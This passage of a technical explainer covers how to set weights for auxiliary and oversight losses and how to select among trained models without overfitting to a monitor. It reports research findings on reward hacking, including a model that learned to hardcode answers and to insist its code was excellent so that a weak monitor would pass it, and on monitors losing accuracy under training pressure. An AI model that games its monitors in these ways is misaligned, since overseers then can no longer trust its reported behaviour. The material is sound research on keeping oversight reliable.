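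Ramirez and colleagues tested this on the classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They used the same 20 numbers first as fixed weights and then as step sizes. The 14 smallest fixed weights left the probability at 54% or lower, and the other six pushed it to 75% or higher. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier moved too slowly. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment mainly shows that the step size is easier to tune than a fixed weight. The extra computing time was about 5% here and under 2% in the sparsity task.

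Constraints can also produce trade-offs that no fixed weight does. In the earlier example with losses cos x and sin x, a limit of 0.7 on the auxiliary loss led to x = 0.775, very near the compromise at π/4. The plain update did not converge on this problem, so the researchers had to damp the changes to the multiplier, which adds another setting to tune.

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight, but it applies to the auxiliary loss only on the training data, and the loss may exceed it on new data. The auxiliary loss may also be a poor proxy for the property it is meant to secure. When Ferreira and colleagues put a limit on their explanation loss, the classifier relied more on the highlighted words but did worse on every other set of reviews. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for firm requirements and think penalties may suit proxies that have no clear threshold.

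### Adaptive KL controllers

An adaptive KL controller applies the same idea to β. The developer sets a target divergence, and β rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. In a common version, the relative error is

e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

and the update is new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e). If the divergence is twice the target, e is cut off at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes about 35 such updates. A decaying schedule, by contrast, lowers β on a fixed timetable whatever the model does.

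A KL target is easier to reuse across experiments than β. If a developer doubles every reward, the controller should settle at about twice the β and the same divergence. The controller can also partly compensate for an estimator that pulls too hard towards the reference, by lowering β. But K3 in the reward can push the model away from the reference, and the controller would then increase the divergence further.

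The controller does not determine how far the model should move. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence at every β. The best target would therefore be the divergence at which gold reward peaks, but finding that peak requires true-reward scores.

### Limits located with true scores

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used such scores to set limits on the proxy rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy reward measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and variety stood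 in for the true reward.

When the researchers trained on either proxy alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the proxy value at which the true score started to fall its proxy point. Because the two proxies were correlated, they also fitted a surface to the true score as a function of both. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

Training then minimised the KL divergence while requiring each proxy reward to reach its proxy point, instead of maximising reward under a KL penalty as usual. In the most successful version, the multipliers could become negative, which pushed a reward back down after it overshot its proxy point.

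Over five seeds, this version scored higher than ordinary training with fixed weights. The researchers chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to locate the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The constrained method also held up better when they trained three times as long. Not every form of constraint helped. A version that maximised the proxies but capped each at its proxy point did less well, which the researchers attribute to instability.

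Setting the limits 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. A developer therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of where the peak is. Limits from the joint surface worked better than limits from each proxy separately.

To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the limits during a single run of double length, using occasional true scores to guide the changes. This performed well with far less total training. They caution that the range of achievable limits was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. Dai and colleagues later adapted the approach to a single learned reward model. They found the proxy point by training without a KL penalty and scoring the results with their gold model, so this version, like the others, needs some access to the true objective.

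### Balancing losses automatically

Automatic balancing comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) divides the methods into those that balance losses and those that balance gradients. *MAdam* (2026) describes several of them. GradNorm adjusts the weights so that the gradient norms approach set proportions, giving slower-learning tasks a larger share. If the task gradient has norm 0.5 and the auxiliary gradient has norm 0.02, equal shares require a weight of 25 on the auxiliary loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did a similar calculation for their monitor losses, but only once. Ross and colleagues equalised the losses rather than the gradient norms.

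Uncertainty weighting learns a noise level σ for each loss and weights the loss by 1/(2σ²). Its usual objective adds log σ for each loss to keep σ from growing without limit. For a loss of size L, the best σ² is then L, so the weight is 1/(2L). A loss of 5 gets a weight of 0.1, and a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 50. The weight on a monitor loss therefore grows as the loss shrinks, whether the model has stopped cheating or has learned to hide it.

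Several studies have found that well-chosen fixed weights do at least as well. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on three image datasets, two of street scenes and one of indoor scenes. The figures are average changes in performance relative to a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

| Method | NuScenes (streets) | CityScapes (streets) | NYUv2 (indoors) |
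|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.14% | −10.62% | −0.97% |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | +0.44% | +1.42% | +6.73% |
| Uncertainty weighting | −0.95% | −5.69% | +3.06% |
| GradNorm | −1.07% | −12.11% | −0.96% |
| AutoScale, equal gradients | −0.65% | −0.20% | +5.85% |
| AutoScale, low condition number | +0.37% | +0.03% | +5.67% |

The weights found by search performed best on all three datasets, although picking the best of 20 runs somewhat overstates their quality. The search also took a lot of compute. One run on NuScenes took 156 hours, so 20 runs would take more than 3,000.

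Yang and colleagues designed AutoScale to get most of this benefit from one run. They noticed that weights that performed well tended to produce gradients of similar size and a low condition number, meaning that no combination of the gradients dominates the rest. AutoScale adjusts the weights towards one of these patterns during the first fifth of training, then fixes them at the average of their most recent values. Its results were close to those of the full search on two datasets. GradNorm also equalises gradients but did much worse, so keeping the weights fixed may be part of AutoScale's advantage.

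Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, are more favourable to the balancing methods. They retrained the network with the loss weights fixed at the values a balancing method had reached by the end of training.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a balancing run | Best balancing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
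| Properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Fixed weights recovered nearly all of the gain, probably because the automatic weights had settled at nearly constant values. But finding the fixed weights required a balancing run first, and they were less reliable. On the molecule problem, weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results ranging from about −50% to −95%. Gama and Grassi conclude that the newest balancing methods are better when a search would take too much compute.

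None of these comparisons tests an oversight loss. They treat every task as equally important, whereas a developer may want an auxiliary loss to have a small influence or a dominant one. Equal gradient norms give an effective dose of 1, which is not necessarily better than 0.2 or 5. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) also finds that existing methods can perform much worse after a loss is changed nonlinearly, even if the order of its values stays the same. For example, squaring a positive loss preserves that order but multiplies the gradient by twice the loss.

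### Learning the weight from held-out data

*Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) also argues that methods which assume all tasks are equally important are less suited to auxiliary learning. Its method learns from data how to combine the auxiliary losses so that they help the main task as much as possible.

Methods of this kind alternate between two updates. One trains the model at the current weights, and the other changes the weights to lower the main task's loss on held-out data. For a single training step with learning rate η, raising λ slightly changes the held-out loss at the rate

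−η · (gradient of held-out task loss · gradient of L_aux)

The dot between the gradients means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the held-out gradient is (0.6, 0.2) and the auxiliary gradient is (0.5, −0.1), the sum is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Because the sum is positive, a higher λ would lower the held-out loss, so the method raises λ. If the auxiliary gradient were (−0.5, 0.4), the sum would be −0.22 and the method would lower λ.

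A weight also affects training over many steps, and these effects are harder to calculate. Chen, Wang and colleagues approximate them in *Module-Aware Optimization for Auxiliary Learning* by treating the last several steps as if they had all happened at the current parameters. They also learn a separate weight for each part of the network, because an auxiliary loss can help the early layers and harm the later ones. They use a small part of the validation data to learn these weights and the full validation set to choose the final model. They report better performance on the main task than with earlier methods.

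Performance on the main task is the wrong criterion for setting the weight of an oversight loss. If a monitor penalty prevents cheating but makes honest solutions slightly rarer, the method will reduce the penalty's weight. On Decoy MNIST, tuning on held-out images with the same misleading squares would push the weight towards zero, as ordinary validation does. The calculation would work equally well with a held-out loss that measured the target property, such as accuracy on images with scrambled squares, but the developer would have to collect those data.

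### Calibration with true-reward scores

HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores, ranks them by proxy score, and calculates how much selection pressure gives the highest average true reward. It does this without training a model. The true scores might come from a stronger reward model that takes too much computing power for everyday use.

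For best-of-n, if u is a response's proxy rank from 0 to 1, the average true reward is

∫ true reward(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1

Suppose the true reward at rank u is u − u⁹/2, which rises with u until the top 17% of responses, where it falls. The average true reward is 0.45 for a single response, 0.66 for the best of 6 and 0.53 for the best of 100. HedgeTune finds the number of responses at which the slope of this average is zero, which is 6.1 here, and rounds it to 6.

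Khalaf and colleagues tested the algorithm with proxy reward models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 labelled pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. The algorithm located the peak when the true reward rose and then fell, and chose the unmodified reference model when the proxy was misleading throughout. The tests used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all, so they do not show how small a sample would be enough.

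HedgeTune adjusts how responses are selected from a finished model rather than a training weight, but the formula for the exact KL-penalised solution extends the idea to β. For each prompt, a developer can multiply the true score of every sampled response by exp(proxy score/β), add up the results and divide by the sum of the multipliers. This estimates the true reward at any β from a single set of responses. The estimate becomes unreliable at low β, where a few responses with high proxy scores dominate the average and the set may not contain the exploits that the model would eventually learn in training.

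### Several KL strengths from one trained model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, approximate the results of training at other values of β by combining a trained model with its reference during text generation. In the exact solution, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that ratio to a power s makes it proportional to exp(s·r/β), which is the ratio for the solution at β/s. So one model trained at β = 0.1 determines the solution at 0.2 (s = 0.5) and at 0.01 (s = 10).

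For each next token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The method mixes the two models' scores:

s · (trained model's logit) + (1 − s) · (reference's logit)

If the reference gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the trained model's odds of "yes" are 9 to 1. These odds become 3 to 1 at s = 0.5 and 81 to 1 at s = 2. The rule is exact for probabilities of whole responses but approximate when applied one token at a time.

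To test it, Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then used it to imitate training at six values of β between 0.01 and 0.2. They also retrained a model at each value for comparison, and used PaLM 2, a large Google model, to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models performed similarly, and in both cases a β below 0.1 would have been better. In a second task, rewriting a list of arguments as prose, the model invented content when s was small, wrote faithful text at s = 2, and copied sentences and produced stray symbols at s = 5.

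Because running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, the researchers suggest using the method to find promising values of β and retraining only at those values. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on the same mixing rule to adjust how strongly a finished model is aligned.

The method covers only KL penalties, and it can amplify only what one training run has learned. A run at β = 0.1 may never sample an exploit that a run at β = 0.01 would find and reinforce, so the imitation could make a low β look safer than it is. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with reference resets also suggest caution, because models that should in theory have been identical reached different gold rewards by different training paths.

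## Choosing a weight without overfitting to the proxy

A developer who trains twenty models at different settings and keeps the one with the best monitor score has optimised against the monitor, even if that score played no part in training. This is best-of-n selection over whole models instead of single responses. It is also subject to the winner's curse, because the monitor's mistakes have probably raised the highest score.

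### How far the winner's score overstates its quality

Suppose a monitor scores twenty configurations whose true quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and each score includes an independent, normally distributed error, also with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of twenty normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring configuration's expected score is about 2.64 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and the configuration's true quality is only about 1.32 above the mean.

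Selection still helped, since a configuration picked at random would have an expected lead of zero. But a developer who trusted the score would expect twice the real improvement. Trying 100 configurations would raise the winner's true lead to 1.77 and its apparent lead to 3.55, so a wider search also increases the overestimate.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In some runs with 16 questions, which started from instructions that were already good, the score rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, while held-out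 accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. These loops reused the same questions for up to twenty rounds, so a single sweep of weights should overfit less. Repeatedly adding weights after looking at the scores is closer to what these loops do.

More data helps if the error comes from sampling. In the example, scoring four times as many responses would cut the error variance to 0.25 and raise the winner's true lead to 1.67. Statisticians can also correct the reported result. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) shows how to compute valid confidence intervals for a selected winner, even when the candidates' errors are correlated.

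Neither remedy corrects a blind spot, because a monitor that misses one kind of cheating will miss it in any number of responses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) illustrates this with a constructed example that has no random noise. An analyst fits a model of how an outcome depends on the strength of a treatment, and keeps separate data for evaluation. The model is accurate on past data, but it recommends the strongest treatment and predicts an outcome about as good as the best possible, when the real outcome is zero.

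### Errors shared by the training and selection monitors

Training against one monitor can make a second monitor less reliable for choosing among the resulting models. Models trained under different configurations differ in how much evasion they learned, and if the second monitor has the same blind spots as the first, it will overrate the most evasive models the most. The table extends the example of twenty configurations.

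| Error in the selection monitor | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Independent, variance 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Independent, variance 3 | 3.73 | 0.93 |
| Variance 1, plus 1.5 points of undeserved score for each point of lost quality | 2.09 | −0.84 |

In the last row, the worst configurations are also the best at hiding their flaws from the monitor, so choosing by the monitor's score is worse than choosing at random. The selected configuration's true quality is 1.87 times the covariance between quality and score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Selection therefore does harm once that covariance turns negative, the same point at which further training pressure starts to do harm under the exact KL-penalised solution. An error that raised all twenty scores equally would not change which configuration is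 selected, but it could make an unacceptable model look acceptable.

Experiments have found such shared errors. Wong and colleagues trained three runs against one language-model judge, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and the researchers note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Still, a developer who used one of the other three judges to choose a weight would have favoured much of the same evasion.

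*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post on work at Aether Research, examined more varied pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems that it could pass by hardcoding answers, and penalized it with either a language-model monitor or a probe. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at separating cheats from honest code, and training against weak language-model monitors made the probes worse. Training against the strongest monitor tended to improve the others. In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was excellent. A stronger monitor not used in training still rated the cheats as suspicious, but it began to rate honest code as suspicious too. The probability that it ranked a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest answer fell from 99.6% to 81%.

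The post covers one model and one environment with few runs, so its results for particular pairs are tentative. It does show that using a different type of monitor for selection does not guarantee different errors. It recommends having evidence or a theoretical reason to expect that a held-out measure will remain reliable through training.

### Validation data for changed conditions

The best weight also depends on what the selection data represent. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares methods for training image classifiers to work in new environments. For each method, it tries 20 random settings and uses each of three rules to pick one. One method, IRM, adds an auxiliary loss that encourages a model to use features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. The table shows test accuracy on Colored MNIST, where the link between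 a digit's colour and its label changes between environments.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The auxiliary loss appears useless under the first rule but adds almost 12 points under the last. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. They do not accept the last rule as a fair benchmark because it requires data from the environment where the model will be used. They allowed only 20 checks against that data per method and did not allow it to be used to choose when to stop training.

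Colored MNIST is an extreme case, much like Decoy MNIST. Access to the test environment added only about 2 points on average across all seven datasets. But an oversight loss is often meant for cases like Colored MNIST, where a shortcut works in training and fails later.

### How a reused test stops being a test

A good selection measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used to make choices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables. None of the variables had any relation to the label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples because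 the analyst had used those examples to choose the variables.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns about the held-out data. It compares the training result with the held-out result and, if the two are close, returns only the training result. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times. The developer therefore learns little about the held-out data unless the two results differ, which is a sign of overfitting.

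A simpler safeguard is to reveal only whether a model passes. Dwork and colleagues prove that after k yes-or-no answers, the chance that the next test gives a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a model chosen without seeing any answers. If that chance is one in a million with no answers, it is at most about one in a thousand after ten. These guarantees cover chance error in the test data, and limiting how often the developer sees results does not correct for failures the test cannot detect.

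### A procedure for choosing the weight

A developer can combine these precautions with the earlier advice on sweeps:

1. Before the sweep, write down the largest acceptable loss of task performance, the measure of the target property and the rule for choosing among weights.
2. Use separate measures for training, selection and final testing, and look for ones that fail in different ways. A coding model might train against a probe, with hidden tests for selection, as in the HackTrace experiments, and human review of new problems at the end.
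3. Sweep the effective dose rather than the nominal weight, including zero, with several seeds at each dose.
4. Choose from a range of doses with similar results, not the single best point. The effective dose can drift during training even at a fixed weight, so a good result that depends on an exact dose may not last.
5. Rerun the chosen weight on fresh seeds, and leave the original runs out of the estimate.
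6. Continue the fresh runs well past the planned length, checking that cheating does not return.
7. Apply the final test once.

A result from Wong and colleagues shows why the seeds should be fresh. They trained a probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs, then used it as a monitor. In new runs with the same three seeds, the trained model's internal activity did not drift away from what the probe could detect. But with seven other seeds, the probe's score for identical text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

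The invented sweep below applies the procedure to a coding model with a probe penalty in its loss. Hidden tests measure cheating, and each row averages five seeds.

| Effective dose | Problems solved honestly | Flagged by the training probe | Cheating by hidden tests | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 31% | 27% to 35% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 19% | 22% | 17% to 27% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 11% | 9% | 7% to 11% |
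| 0.2 | 50% | 7% | 8% | 6% to 10% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 4% | 8% | 6% to 11% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 2% | 6% | 1% to 19% |
| 1.6 | 43% | 1% | 17% | 4% to 38% |

The developer decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 3 points in honest solutions, which rules out a weight of 1.6. The probe flagged the fewest solutions at that weight, and among the remaining weights it flagged the fewest at 0.8. The average cheating rate measured by the hidden tests is also lowest at 0.8, but the five runs at that weight cheated at rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 19%. The standard error of that average is about 3.3 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that 0.8 is better.

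The stability rule, also fixed in advance, is that halving or doubling the dose must not raise cheating by more than 5 points. A dose of 0.8 fails because cheating is 11 points higher at 1.6, and 0.1 fails because cheating is 13 points higher at 0.05. Both 0.2 and 0.4 pass, and the developer chooses 0.2 because it puts less pressure on the probe.

Suppose five new seeds at a dose of 0.2 then average 9% cheating, and 10% after three times the planned training. The developer had required a rate below 15% in the final human review, and the reviewers find 12%, so the model passes. If they had found 20%, and the developer then tried 0.4 and had the same reviewers check the same problems, the developer would be using the final test to choose the dose. A second attempt would need new problems, and preferably a new kind of check.

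The final test must also be large enough. If the true cheating rate is 10%, a sample of 64 responses has a standard error of 3.75 points, while a sample of 1,000 has a standard error below 1 point. Hu and Tang found the same limitation in their own audits, where testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain but left single estimates off by about 6 points.

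The sweep takes 35 runs, not counting reruns, which is impractical for the largest models. A developer could run the sweep on a smaller model and repeat only the runs at the chosen weight at full scale. Steps 5 to 7 matter more with this approach because the stable range may move as models grow.

### Whether a monitor should have any training weight

Some researchers would set the training weight of every monitor to zero. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its reasoning or on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour. He reasons that training on the detector teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer see what the model is doing when they most need to. Cundy and Gleave also call it generally unwise to optimise against monitoring metrics, although training with their lie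 detector did produce honest models under some conditions.

Selection with a monitor is also optimisation, so advocates of this position need to explain why it is safer than training against the monitor. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example. Suppose 10 of 100 training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Nine aligned and nine misaligned models then pass, so a developer who tries methods at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so, nearly all the models pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

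The amount of feedback also differs greatly. One of Wong's coding runs used 256 responses in each of 400 steps, so a monitor could supply over 100,000 scores to train a single model, while choosing among twenty finished models uses only twenty scores.

The example assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 100 methods instead succeeded or failed together, with a 10% chance of success, a model that passed after four failures would almost certainly be misaligned. Runs in a weight sweep are far from independent because they share their data, starting model and monitor. Developers also tend to use earlier scores to decide what to try next. According to the post, this can overfit, but it is probably a much smaller problem than training on the detector.

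A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against both always and never training on the proxy. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. In the reply's example, 10% of models are aligned and an aligned model is 9 times as likely to pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training against the test made it useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, that chance would rise to 60%. But it would be hard to find out that the share had risen, because the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

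That is the case for training against some monitors and holding others back. Several experiments described earlier support it, including those with HackTrace's heavier penalties and those with probes that researchers updated throughout training. Static accuracy does not show which monitors will work this way, so the conditions need testing in a pilot run, where the developer can train against one monitor and check whether the others still separate known cheating from honest work. The Aether Research results suggest testing each combination, because the researchers could not have predicted which pairs would fail. Checking the held-back monitors a few times during the main run can catch a decline early, but each decision to stop or adjust training based on those checks also selects on the held-back monitors.

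Keeping a monitor out of training also requires reliable procedures. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that accidental pressure on measures meant to be held out can leave developers radically misled by their evaluations. CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning. But after OpenAI accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning, a score for how well monitors could use that reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, considers this moderately strong evidence against a serious loss. To check, OpenAI repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, but not that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

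The two sides disagree least about faults that a developer can verify in another way. If hidden tests reveal whether code works, the developer can still detect cheating even if a monitor for it fails in training. For deception about a model's goals there may be no such check, so a monitor that detects it is much more useful if it is kept out of training.
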